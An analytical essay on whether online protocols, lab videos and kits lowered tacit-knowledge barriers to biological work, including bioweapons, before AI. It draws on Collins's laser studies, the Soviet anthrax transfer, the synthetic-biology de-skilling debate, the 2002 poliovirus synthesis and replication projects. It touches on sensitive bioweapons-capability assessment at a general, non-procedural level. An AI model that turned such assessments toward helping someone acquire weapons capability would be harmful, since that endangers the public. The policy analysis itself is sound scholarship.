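# Whether online tutorials and videos had already eroded tacit-knowledge barriers before AI

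## What is tacit knowledge, and what would count as eroding it?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person or team has not put, or cannot put, into words. Explicit knowledge is what people have set down in words, numbers, diagrams or code, such as a textbook or a protocol, the step-by-step description of a laboratory procedure. The distinction comes from the philosophy and sociology of science, but it also matters in security policy. Some specialists on biological weapons hold that these weapons are hard to copy mainly because making them depends on tacit knowledge, which documents do not convey.

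From the 2000s on, protocols, filmed demonstrations and advice forums for laboratory work spread across the internet. If they taught the skills that scientific papers leave out, they had already lowered the tacit-knowledge barrier before AI models could help, and AI adds less than it seems to. Whether they did depends on what kind of knowledge the barrier consists of and what counts as lowering it.

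### Things people know but cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. She relies on small muscular acts while attending to the road, and she would ride worse if she attended to those acts. Polanyi thought that more bookish work had the same structure. A medical student can read the list of symptoms for a disease, but the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

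One objection is that people teach skills all the time, so the knowledge must be tellable after all. Polanyi answered that teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. A pupil who bridges the gap between what the teacher conveys and what the pupil has to do has discovered something the teacher could not say. Polanyi accepted that breaking a skill down into its movements may help in training, though the learner still has to find the knack of coordinating them. His account therefore doesn't rule out a video that makes the gap much narrower, but experiments are needed to determine how much narrower.

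Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what look like several different things. The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. He conceded that all his earlier writing had conflated them.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that could be put into words but hasn't been, either because someone is keeping it secret or because they haven't realised that another person needs it. If you lend a friend your flat and forget to mention that the key turns the wrong way, your friend lacks a piece of relational tacit knowledge that you could supply in one text message.

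Somatic tacit knowledge is skill of hand and eye that a person acquires by practice. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in that society. Collins, quoted on the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), distinguishes the two by saying that balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it in traffic takes collective knowledge as well. Natural language is another example of collective knowledge, since no single speaker decides what counts as correct.

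Collins ranks the three kinds of tacit knowledge by how strongly they resist being made explicit, from relational (least) through somatic to collective (most). In his view, people could in principle spell out the first two, but nobody can foresee how to spell out collective knowledge. Even when a skill can be spelled out, the description may not be enough to teach it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, discusses Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle, which relates the curve of the turn to the speed and the angle of tilt. No human can ride by following the formula, though a fast enough robot might.

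Online tutorials and forums are most likely to erode relational tacit knowledge, because a forum reply can supply a detail that the instructions left out. Somatic skill should be harder to erode, because people can't train their hands by watching someone else.

### The laser builders

Collins's best-known evidence comes from physics. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had first operated two years earlier and kept secret. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and a person who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) tracked down seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed members of each, as well as members of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. The case suited the purpose because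 it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff from a laboratory that already had a working laser, and one visit was often not enough.

Scientists left some details out of the articles on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. Experts left out other details because they did not know that those details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes builders who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally stood a big, heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode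 too long, and the laser would not work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor up near the electrode.

Experts could also be wrong about their own device. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

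People overstate the study when they cite it as proof that documents cannot carry skill. Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without any help, and noted that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced design. He later judged that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge, the kind that can be put into words. A photograph from the right angle might have been enough to fix the problem with the lead. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* goes further and asks whether the short lead was an item of *knowledge* at all, since no one knew it mattered and people just copied it. This objection makes video look more useful, because a camera also copies things that nobody thought to mention.

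There is some evidence on the other side. By the time Collins wrote, one journal had published unusually detailed instructions for the laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that set out to follow them first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right.

A later case shows how much personal contact a difficult technique may need. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about 20 years, and no Western laboratory could match them. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Moscow team then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian physicist returned the following summer, and the group finally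 got the measurement to work after some 90 hours at the apparatus in one week. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. The visits also led the Glasgow group to trust the Moscow results before they had seen a high reading themselves, and this trust kept them trying. A written protocol gives beginners much less reason to believe that repeated failures are their own fault.

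Both cases involve physicists working on new apparatus before online video. They show that skilled people with good documents can get stuck, but not how often this happens with older, routine techniques that thousands of people already practise.

### Why know-how might gate biological weapons

Arguments about biological weapons usually start from a comparison with nuclear ones. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the technology for making either is expensive, specialised and hard to hide. Biological weapons have no comparable material barrier, because most of the equipment and materials have ordinary medical or industrial uses. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the George Mason University biodefence scholar argues that the barrier is knowledge, since very few programmes have succeeded even though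 the materials are accessible. Many officials have instead concluded from that accessibility that biological weapons must be easy to make. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and experience with one transfers poorly to the next.

She bases this largely on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. One of the Russians first told her that terrorists could of course do it. She then asked him to go through the stages one at a time, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, until he decided that it was not so simple. Questioning him this way was bound to turn up many difficulties, so his answers are weak evidence of how high the barrier is, but they are better evidence that experts lose sight of what they know.

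Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* divides the relevant know-how by who holds it. Personal knowledge is the skill a person builds up over years of practice, and some of it is unconscious. Communal knowledge belongs to a team and no single member has all of it, so it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. (This is narrower than Collins's collective knowledge, which belongs to a whole society.) Organisational knowledge consists of the habits and ways of working that determine whether people in an institution learn from each other. Such learning is harder in a covert programme because secrecy keeps apart the people who need to talk.

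Her main example is the transfer of the Soviet anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Even then, the plant needed three more years of experimentation to adapt the process to its own equipment, staff and surroundings. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. She reports that another facility also could not make a Soviet smallpox weapon until the weapon's designers were on site.

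History is unlikely to offer a much more direct test of whether documents are enough, and in this case they were not. The staff at Stepnogorsk were professionals with state support, which suggests that an untrained group with the same papers would have done worse. But the plant was trying to manufacture on an industrial scale, and a small group with smaller aims would not face all of the same problems. We also cannot know how long the plant would have taken if no one had come to help. And much of the five years was spent adapting the process to a new site, which requires skill but is a different problem from lacking it.

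Olvera makes the same argument about ordinary laboratory work in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. He says people learn biology as they learn plumbing or surgery, by watching someone, failing repeatedly and being corrected, and that decades of available instructions haven't changed this. One reader who reported having done such work replied that the essay exaggerated, and that basic coordination and first-year university training would cover most of what it described. Neither offers a measurement. My guess is that both are right about different tasks, but finding out would require measuring how beginners perform in a laboratory.

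### Four things "erosion" can mean

Erosion here means a fall in the personal training or expert contact a person needs to complete a task. De-skilling means a fall in the skill the task itself demands, for example because a kit, machine or service does part of it. The two are easy to confuse because both let less experienced people succeed, and policy analysts have long argued over de-skilling. Collins's account of how difficult procedures become routine helps to separate them. He describes several ways this happens: contact between scientists brings out what nobody had thought to say, better science turns unnoticed habits into stated rules, skills that no one can state still spread from person to person, or somebody packages the whole procedure in a "turnkey" form that replaces the need for tacit knowledge. The last of these is de-skilling, so a tutorial would have to work in one of the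 other ways, and without the personal contact that Collins thought most of them needed.

Even with de-skilling set aside, people who say that the internet eroded the barrier may be making any of four claims:

1. Instructions became available. A dated survey of what protocols, videos and forums covered, and who could get at them, would settle this. It would say nothing about whether anyone learned from them.
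2. Viewers learned from them. This calls for experiments that compare people who watched a demonstration with similar people who did not, and that test what they can do with their hands. A quiz, or a question about how confident they feel, measures something else.
3. Learners could complete single tasks. Here the evidence is a novice, meaning a person with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, at a bench with online material and no expert to ask. The researcher has to fix in advance what counts as success.
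4. Learners could complete a whole project. This needs trials that run from start to finish on harmless stand-ins, or histories of amateurs and groups who tried something long and complicated on their own.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, the laser builders had a considerable literature and still needed visits. A student may learn a movement from a film and then fail at the task because the sample was already bad.

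The step from single tasks to a whole project is the one people most often skip, and simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose a harmless project has ten stages and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the stages are independent and the novice gets one attempt at each, the chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With three attempts at each stage, the chance of passing any one stage rises to 99.2%, and the chance of finishing rises to about 92%. The same success rate on single tasks can therefore mean probable failure or probable success on the whole project, depending on whether the novice can try again. Trying again takes time and materials, and the novice must also notice that something has gone wrong, which requires judgement that beginners tend to lack. The calculation also leaves out the work of fitting the stages together, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks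 much of the difficulty lies.

All four claims also depend on whose abilities are in question. The baseline is what a given person could achieve with the resources available without AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed out to Hear This Idea that a group with no training, a career biologist and a former weapons scientist start from very different places, so there is no single baseline for "the internet". The marginal contribution of AI is the change in a person's chance of success when AI is added to their baseline resources, which is hard to measure. A low baseline does not by itself imply a large contribution from AI. A model may help novices a great deal if they fail with the internet because they lack written advice that fits their problem, but hardly at all if they fail because they lack manual skill.

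## What did people fear before AI, and did they blame tutorials or kits?

Long before anyone worried about AI models, people predicted that amateurs would soon be able to do dangerous biology. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley dates the prediction to the 1980s and says that analysts have repeated it for each new technology since. It became much more common after 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The field of synthetic biology was starting at about the same time. Its founders wanted to build organisms from standard genetic parts, roughly as engineers build circuits from transistors, so that far more people could do it, and security analysts believed this would happen.

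Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, collected many of the resulting warnings. In 2003 Rob Carlson, an early promoter of synthetic biology, wrote that skills would inevitably spread. In 2006 the weapons experts Jonathan Tucker and Raymond Zilinskas expected companies to turn the field's reagents and tools into kits that amateurs could buy. In 2008 Markus Schmidt, who led a European project on the field's ethics and safety, asked readers to imagine practically anybody of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage.

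Most of these warnings were about kits, standard parts, machines and cheap DNA. When the writers mentioned information, they usually meant published research and the genome sequences of dangerous organisms, which anyone could download. They said much less about online lessons in lab technique.

### The "assault" on tacit knowledge

Mukunda, Oye and Mohr, two political scientists at MIT and a chemist at Boston University, made the best-known version of the claim in *What rough beast?* (2009). They wrote that synthetic biology included "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge in bioengineering". They based this on long interviews with eight leading figures in synthetic biology and biosecurity, then shorter ones with more than 30 other people. One founder of the field told them that removing the "lore" from biological work was a major personal goal.

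The assault they described came from standard parts that behave predictably, machines that copy and join pieces of DNA, and software for designing organisms. They didn't list tutorials. In their historical example, the French army sent the blueprints of its main field gun to American factories during the First World War, but the factories couldn't make good enough guns until French workmen came over to show them how. Today, they wrote, a sophisticated automated factory would need only an emailed design file. Such a factory would succeed because its machines do the work that once took a gunmaker's skill, not because the instructions are better.

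They expected that if the programme worked, more people would be able to engineer organisms and the gap between the best laboratories and ordinary ones would narrow.

People who quote the "assault" sentence tend to leave out how cautious the rest of the article is. Mukunda and colleagues were describing what a research programme hoped to do. They conceded that progress in biotechnology had largely not yet replaced the tacit knowledge needed for weapons, and they thought synthetic biology would barely affect security in the near term. Mukunda and Oye were both working for a large American synthetic biology centre at the time.

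Mukunda and colleagues did describe one way people were learning skills: the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, in which student teams spend months designing and building a biological system. It grew from five teams and 50 participants in 2004 to 112 teams and 1,700 participants in 2009. Mukunda and colleagues thought these students were acquiring a baseline competence. But the students worked in university laboratories with experienced staff nearby, so their progress is very weak evidence of what a person could learn alone from a website.

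### Tucker changes his emphasis

By 2011 Tucker, who had co-written the 2006 warning about kits, was treating the matter as unsettled, and *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* set out both sides. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, a researcher then at Cornell University, thought the need for tacit knowledge would keep terrorists from using the most advanced methods. Chris Chyba of Princeton thought automation and commercial products would bring those methods within reach of people with only basic scientific skills.

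Tucker argued that only some techniques had been de-skilled. Several methods more than 20 years old had become much easier, including the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times. Undergraduates and even advanced high school students could now use a few such methods. But in whole-genome synthesis, only a few steps had become easy, and the hardest work came after the supplier had delivered the DNA.

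He was also wary of forecasts, citing research by Helen Anne Curry, a historian of science, on plant breeding between 1925 and 1955. Agricultural interests in those years promised that amateur gardeners would soon be using radium, X-rays and chemicals to create new plants. The methods produced new roses and orchids, but amateurs never took them up as promised.

A scientist may still need tacit knowledge to use a kit in a particular experiment. Tucker could not tell whether kits and automation would let non-experts do advanced work or would only save experienced scientists time and tedium. He wanted researchers to find out by interviewing scientists, watching them work and studying past attempts to move a technology between laboratories. He saw the new video journals as a sign that tacit knowledge was becoming more important, though others might have seen them as a sign that it was easier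 to get.

This more careful article had little influence. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) found in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* that other writers had cited it five times, compared with 96 times for the 2006 article. The 2006 article came out five years earlier, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

### The web enters the argument

The claim that the internet itself was spreading tacit knowledge came from a different source, the secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. Marris and colleagues quote a passage from the secretariat's paper on new science for the treaty's 2011 review conference. In it, the secretariat conceded that first-class research still relied heavily on tacit knowledge, but said that web technologies were helping to transfer this knowledge by creating "worldwide formal or informal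 learning communities or partnerships". It also suggested later study of how kits and other resources were letting less skilled people do work that had once required significant training.

The official version of the fear put the web and kits almost side by side. Its claim about the web is narrower than it first looks, because a learning community consists of people who answer each other's questions. Two trained biologists who solve a problem over a video call are exchanging tacit knowledge, much as Collins's laser builders did by telephone. This doesn't show that a stranger can pick up the same knowledge from a recording. The quoted passage also gives no measurement of either effect.

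The treaty's members then made science and technology a standing item for their meetings from 2012 to 2015. For the first year they chose machines that read and make DNA, computational tools and systems biology, which again put equipment at the centre of the discussion. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Advances in enabling technologies* (2012) updated the earlier paper with these topics in mind.

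In August 2014 the secretariat reported a growing need for tacit knowledge in the life sciences, which looks like the opposite trend. Researchers had so much trouble reproducing other laboratories' results that they were being encouraged to reproduce them jointly with the original team. They also had to pool the know-how needed to run expensive and sensitive equipment.

Both statements can be true, since old techniques may get easier to learn while new research gets harder to copy. But Marris and colleagues objected to both. They thought the 2011 paper ignored the skills a person gets only through trial and error or from a master, which no kit can supply, and that the 2014 paper treated tacit knowledge as an alarming new development when it has always been part of science. The second complaint seems right. Failures to reproduce results show that tacit knowledge matters, but laboratories had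 the same trouble in the early 1970s, so the failures alone don't show that the need for it has grown.

Between the secretariat's two papers, Revill and Jefferson published *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (online in 2013, in print in 2014). They argued that changes in science and technology, particularly in information and communications technology, had contributed to a "partial erosion of aspects of tacit knowledge", but also warned that analysts who neglect tacit knowledge get a distorted picture of the threat. Theirs is probably the period's most exact statement of the claim that the internet had eroded tacit-knowledge barriers, and one of the two later co-wrote the main sceptical reply.

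Marris and colleagues divided tacit knowledge much as Collins did, and which parts might have eroded depends on that division. Their weak tacit knowledge is close to his relational kind, which people could write down but haven't. The stronger forms are somatic skill and communal knowledge. Marris and colleagues accepted that people can make some weak tacit knowledge explicit, but denied that the same holds for the stronger forms.

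The sceptics therefore claimed that the internet had affected the part of the barrier that was easiest to remove. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since complained that analysts avoid the problem by treating all tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that someone could write down. Anyone who defines it that way will naturally conclude that the internet has eroded most of it.

### The five "myths"

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris were social scientists at King's College London who had spent years attending meetings on biosecurity and synthetic biology. By a "myth" they meant an assumption that people repeat without feeling any need to support it. They did not mean that it was simply false, or that there was no threat. They picked out five:

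1. *Synthetic biology is de-skilling biology and so helping terrorists.* They replied that professional scientists were still struggling with every stage of the work. Researchers who followed iGEM teams also saw experiments fail over and over, partly because standard parts that worked in one laboratory often didn't work in another.
2. *Amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge and tools.* In their view the more sophisticated amateur projects were mostly the work of trained biologists, and many community laboratories had strict rules on access.
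3. *Cheap DNA made to order will let terrorists create dangerous agents.* A *Guardian* journalist had shown in 2006 that he could order a fragment of smallpox DNA to a residential address. They answered that buying DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, that suppliers could not make every sequence, and that the price had stopped falling in about 2008.
4. *Scientists could design radically new pathogens.* In the experiments that people cited most often, the researchers had not designed the dangerous result, and in one of them it came as a surprise. Soviet weapons scientists had also found that improving one trait in a microbe tended to spoil another.
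5. *Terrorists want biological weapons that cause mass casualties.* The three confirmed attacks or campaigns against people had been small and had killed few or none, and a pathogen is in any case a long way from a weapon.

The evidence on the fifth is the most open to challenge. Jefferson and colleagues say that the perpetrators aimed to cause panic and disruption more than many deaths, but Mukunda and colleagues say that two religious cults had tried to cause mass casualties and failed. A low death toll is better evidence of what the attackers were able to do than of what they wanted.

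The first three myths concern tutorials and kits, and the evidence on them is detailed but limited. It includes close studies of only three iGEM teams. On one team, a student who had hoped to get some laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks, saying the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them. The team gave each task to whoever was already good at it, because teaching someone else would have taken too long. This shows that bench skills take more than a few weeks to learn on a busy project. It doesn't show that the student could never have learned them, or what difference good videos would have made. Nobody in the debate compared people who had online material with people who did not.

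Jefferson and colleagues wrote that synthetic biologists raise money by describing their methods as powerful, and that security experts get attention by describing the same methods as dangerous. They added that scholars who study the social side of science, including themselves, have an interest in showing that science is complicated enough to need them.

### Two meanings of "de-skilling"

In February 2014 the three held a workshop in London for 23 scientists, policy experts, journalists and social scientists, where some of the disagreement turned out to be about the meaning of "de-skilling". Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described the obstacles that weapons programmes had met. A synthetic biologist replied that engineering would remove many of these obstacles, and mentioned the "bulletproof protocols" that laboratories now had for routine procedures. This alarmed the security experts. Other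 synthetic biologists then explained that de-skilling meant something else. One of them pointed out that aircraft makers assemble planes from standard parts by a systematic method, yet hardly anyone on the street could build a plane and fly it.

"De-skilling" can mean that an individual needs less skill to do a task, as it does here. It can also mean that an industry relies on a systematic process, trained teams and expensive equipment instead of a few brilliant craftsmen. This second kind could make a company or a state much more capable but do little for a person working alone. Much of the fear came from mistaking promises about industry for promises about individuals.

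Clarifying the word didn't entirely end the disagreement. On the day the workshop report came out, Drew Endy, one of the field's founders, asked on Twitter what fraction of iGEM teams could reconstruct a virus that summer if the competition's rules were different. Marris said none, because they would lack the tacit knowledge. Endy called that wishful thinking, citing more reliable genetic parts and a tenfold fall in costs. He did not argue that students had learned more from the internet.

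Both camps accepted that tacit knowledge was still an important barrier, that some older techniques had become routine, and that amateurs posed little immediate danger. They disagreed about how far and how soon engineering would reduce the remaining need for skill.

### Who could repeat the poliovirus experiment?

Both sides repeatedly cited an experiment announced in 2002 by a team led by Eckard Wimmer at Stony Brook University in New York. The team had made working poliovirus without starting from any natural virus, using the published genome sequence and pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Commentators feared that the researchers had published a recipe. Wimmer later answered that every method the team used had been in print long before the experiment.

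Vogel interviewed members of the team to find out what the work had required. According to Engel-Glatter's account of the interviews in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*, the hard part was later bench work, of a kind that had been around for more than 20 years, rather than making the DNA, which was partly automated. Team members said that this bench work required training, care and attention to detail, and that even experienced researchers found it difficult. The published protocols gave no indication of this difficulty. Tucker adds that the team relied on subtle tricks and sensory cues, and that it was impossible to reproduce the result without them.

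Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues (2011), in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, concluded that repeating the experiment was very difficult and slow even for virologists who knew the system. They had reviewed 27 assessments of how terrorists might misuse biological research, then asked a panel of experts to score 20 kinds of work by the expertise and equipment required. The panel put 13 of the 20 in the most difficult class for both expertise and equipment. These scores are opinions, but the panel was asked directly about skill, which few of the earlier warnings had considered.

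The interviews are limited evidence because they cover one team, whose members had been accused of handing terrorists a recipe and had good reason to stress how hard the work was. Vogel could describe which parts of the work were difficult, but there is no count of other laboratories that tried and failed. Experts also disagree about how much skill is required. Tucker cites the virologist Jens Kuhn, who thought poliovirus fairly straightforward compared with some other viruses. In 2015 a World Health Organization working group, quoted on Rob Carlson's blog synthesis.cc, said that a skilled technician or an undergraduate could recreate a virus if they had experience working with viruses. That is much less expertise than a team of senior virologists has, though still much more than a novice has.

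The case does show fairly clearly that a bought product and an automated process can take care of one part of a project without making the difficult part any easier. Engel-Glatter argues more generally, against Chyba, that the increasing automation of laboratory processes doesn't mean scientists need less and less tacit knowledge, because the machines may be doing the steps that were never the obstacle.

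### Three explanations for one trend

The warnings conflated three ways a person might do more with less training. Instruction teaches people skills they lack, kits and machines make the task easier, and paid services do it for them.

**Instruction** makes a person more capable without making the task easier. It has the weakest evidence in this debate. The 2011 secretariat paper and Revill and Jefferson both said that communications technology had helped, but nobody measured by how much. Engel-Glatter gives a reason to expect little effect on untrained people, who can't use a published method, or on skilled teams, which can work from textbooks if they have to, though they will lose time. Instruction might still help people who have had some training and get stuck on details. Her argument also concerns the short methods sections of research papers, and a tutorial made for beginners might do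 better.

**Kits and machines** change the task. The manufacturer measures and tests the ingredients beforehand, or builds a device that carries out a series of steps in the right order. The user then has fewer steps to do and fewer chances to make a mistake. This claim is easier to check, because an observer can list the steps the user no longer performs. PCR is the standard example. Its invention won a Nobel Prize, and in 2009 Mukunda and colleagues wrote that an advanced high school student could do it.

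Even PCR is an ambiguous example, though. A high school student who succeeds at it probably has a teacher in the room as well as a machine and ready-made ingredients, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. PCR also still takes some skill with a machine. A group of amateurs in Manchester had working PCR machines but struggled to handle tiny volumes of liquid.

**Paid services** move the task to someone who already has the skill. By 2014 a customer could order DNA online for about 30 US cents per base pair (one "letter" of the genetic code) and receive it by post within days or weeks, without knowing how to make it. For the step it covers, a service provides the strongest evidence that the customer no longer needs the skill, because the customer receives the finished product. But the provider still needs it. Engel-Glatter notes that universities increasingly run central facilities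 for their most advanced machines, and that these need specialist staff to operate them.

Services also differ from tutorials because the supplier can refuse a customer. In 2008 and 2009, two groups of DNA companies wrote rules for checking orders and customers, and the American government issued weaker guidance in 2010. Marris and colleagues doubt that such checks can ever be complete, since whether a sequence is dangerous depends on what someone does with it. Still, a researcher with a university address may be able to do much more than a stranger who has watched the same videos but whom the supplier turns away.

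In practice, the three are often mixed. A kit contains instructions, a video may show how to use a kit, and both may depend on the user ordering some of the materials. This makes it easy to credit the internet with the whole improvement.

A made-up example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that novices attempt a harmless task, such as copying a piece of DNA from a strawberry, and succeed at these rates:

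| | Raw ingredients | Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook only | 10% | 50% |
| Textbook and online videos | 15% | 60% |

The kit accounts for most of novices' rise from 10% in the past to 60% today, though someone comparing only those two figures might credit the internet with all 50 percentage points. Without the videos, novices with a kit would still reach 50%. The videos add 10 points for novices with a kit and 5 for those without one.

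The mistake matters most when the task changes. Companies sell kits for procedures that many customers want to perform. For a novice who tries something unusual and has no kit to buy, the success rate is the 15% in the left-hand column. An analyst who believed tutorials had taught the underlying skill would expect close to 60%.

Crediting tutorials with an effect that comes mostly from the kit can also distort expectations about AI, in either direction. An analyst who believes tutorials added 50 points might conclude that advice is very powerful and that better advice from an AI model will be more powerful still. Another might conclude that the internet has already taught people most of what advice can teach, so AI has little left to add. To avoid these errors, anyone who measures what novices can do without AI has to record which kits, machines and services the novices had, as well as which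 websites they could visit.

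## What did protocol journals and videos add to written methods?

Protocol journals and laboratory videos are the clearest examples of online instruction because they leave the task unchanged. Their founders thought that scientific papers described methods too briefly for anyone to follow, and that fuller text or film would fix this.

### How much do papers leave out?

The most thorough measurement of the gaps in written methods comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers in other laboratories and completed 50. The team could not write a full protocol for any of the 193 without asking the original authors for more detail.

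The team needed only "few" or "some" clarifications for 94 experiments, such as an ingredient's catalogue number or an instrument setting, but rated the need as strong or extreme for 39. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never replied. One responded to a request for details by saying that "a standard procedure was used".

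Much of the missing information was relational tacit knowledge, which the original authors could supply by email. Sometimes readers cannot even tell from a paper that anything is missing. *Reproducibility2020*, a review of efforts to make research more repeatable, notes that authors may modify an established method and still write that they carried it out "as previously described".

The problem with written methods was smaller than the fall from 193 experiments to 50 suggests. The team also dropped experiments because of cost and delay, or because they could not get the original materials. They once waited more than a year for a legal agreement to release a piece of DNA, then gave up and made it themselves. They also had to follow the original experiment closely to test the finding fairly. Someone who only wanted a technique to work could have used whatever materials were available.

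The experiments that followed are better evidence of how far improved instructions can help. The team filled in the gaps as well as they could, and outside experts reviewed the protocols before any laboratory work began. The laboratories started 76 experiments from these improved protocols, and 51 of them needed changes after they had begun. The team could make all the needed changes in only 21 of those 51. In one failed case, they obtained new cells and followed the original authors' suggestions, but still could not get enough of the cells to take up a gene.

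Few people will ever have a more complete written protocol than these laboratories had, but two-thirds of the experiments did not run as written. Errington and colleagues cannot tell how much of this was due to missing know-how. A laboratory may have departed from the protocol without noticing, the original result may have depended on something nobody had identified, or some of the original findings may have been wrong.

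### Protocols and films go online

Scientists were sharing protocols online well before the cancer project began. The database Protocol-Online dates to 1999, and the journals *Nature Protocols* and *Journal of Visualized Experiments* (JoVE) date to 2006, according to *Combining ontologies and workflows to design formal protocols for biological laboratories* (Maccagnan, Riva and colleagues, 2010).

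*Nature Protocols* publishes methods as recipes that mark the critical steps, give the time each part takes and list likely problems with their remedies. Ordinary methods sections rarely do this. However, Maccagnan and colleagues found plenty of vague wording in laboratory protocols in general. They point out that an instruction to dry a sample "briefly" could mean 30 seconds or ten minutes.

JoVE sends a camera operator to the scientists' own laboratory, films the experiment for several hours and cuts the footage to about ten minutes. A written protocol accompanies each film. The journal was free to read until April 2009, when it had published about 300 videos. Dolgin reports in *Video journal goes closed access* that JoVE's chief executive said staying free would have meant charging laboratories $6,000 per video. Universities now had to pay $1,000 to $2,400 a year, and an individual could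 buy a day's access for $19. Authors could also pay extra to make their own film free, and by 2012 the public archive PubMed Central was opening the journal's articles two years after publication. The paywall was therefore only a minor obstacle to a determined outsider.

JoVE's collection grew to about 4,000 videos by 2015, when more than 800 institutions subscribed. Its *Subscriptions* page now lists over 24,000, but that total includes teaching videos as well as research ones. The research collection may have stopped gaining subscribers, since JoVE (2026) offered new research subscriptions only until June 30, 2026. Existing subscribers keep their access.

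The website protocols.io was modelled on the way programmers share code. Teytelman, Stoliartchouk and colleagues (2016) explain in *Protocols.io* that a scientist can attach a comment, picture or video to a single step. The author can answer questions in public and issue a corrected version, and anyone can copy a public protocol and publish a modified one. By 2016, two years after it started, the site held more than 2,000 protocols, but only 800 were public. Reading and publishing were free, though according to *A guide to open science practices for animal research*, some users later had to pay, depending on whether they worked in industry and whether they kept their files private.

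The comments on protocols.io may matter more than video. A reader who gets stuck on a method in an ordinary journal has to email the author, and the next reader with the same problem has to send the same email. On protocols.io, the answer stays beside the relevant step, where later readers can see it. This is a sensible way to collect relational tacit knowledge, but it works only if people ask and someone answers.

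YouTube, which opened in 2005, is free to watch, and anyone can upload a laboratory demonstration without review. By about 2010, someone outside a university could therefore find many films of laboratory work, but would have had to judge the quality of the free ones themselves.

### Two weeks in Edinburgh

JoVE began with a failed attempt to repeat an experiment. *How video publication of laboratory experiments will solve the reproducibility problem* gives the account of Moshe Pritsker, one of JoVE's founders. In 2005, when he was a graduate student in biology at Princeton, his professor asked him to reproduce a method from a prestigious journal. Neither he nor the colleague who tried after him could get it to work. The professor suggested visiting the Edinburgh laboratory that had done the work. Pritsker spent two weeks there and succeeded after he returned to Princeton.

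Pritsker concluded that he could have skipped the trip if he'd had a video to watch, according to BioProcess International's *Videos can help ensure reproducibility of scientific results*. He may have been right, but he never tried it. In two weeks a visitor can watch a procedure several times, ask questions, practise under supervision and use materials that are known to work, while a film only lets him watch. Like the cases of Collins's laser builders and the sapphire measurement, the story shows the value of being there. It would be evidence that a video could replace the visit only if Edinburgh had sent Princeton a film and the film had been enough.

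Pritsker also cites failed replications at two drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, whose staff could not reproduce most of the published findings they tested. He takes this to show that text cannot convey complex technical knowledge. But Amgen's researchers did not work from text alone. Bissell (2013), in *The risks of the replication drive*, says that they tried to contact the original authors and exchange materials, and they still confirmed only 11% of the papers. Some of the unconfirmed findings may have been false, and video could not have made those reproducible.

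Bissell, a cancer biologist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, thought more findings would have held up if companies had been patient enough to send people to the original laboratories. She advised anyone who was stuck to email or phone the authors and, if that failed, to visit them or invite them to visit. She did not mention video in this advice, although JoVE had been publishing for seven years by then.

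### What a camera records, and what it misses

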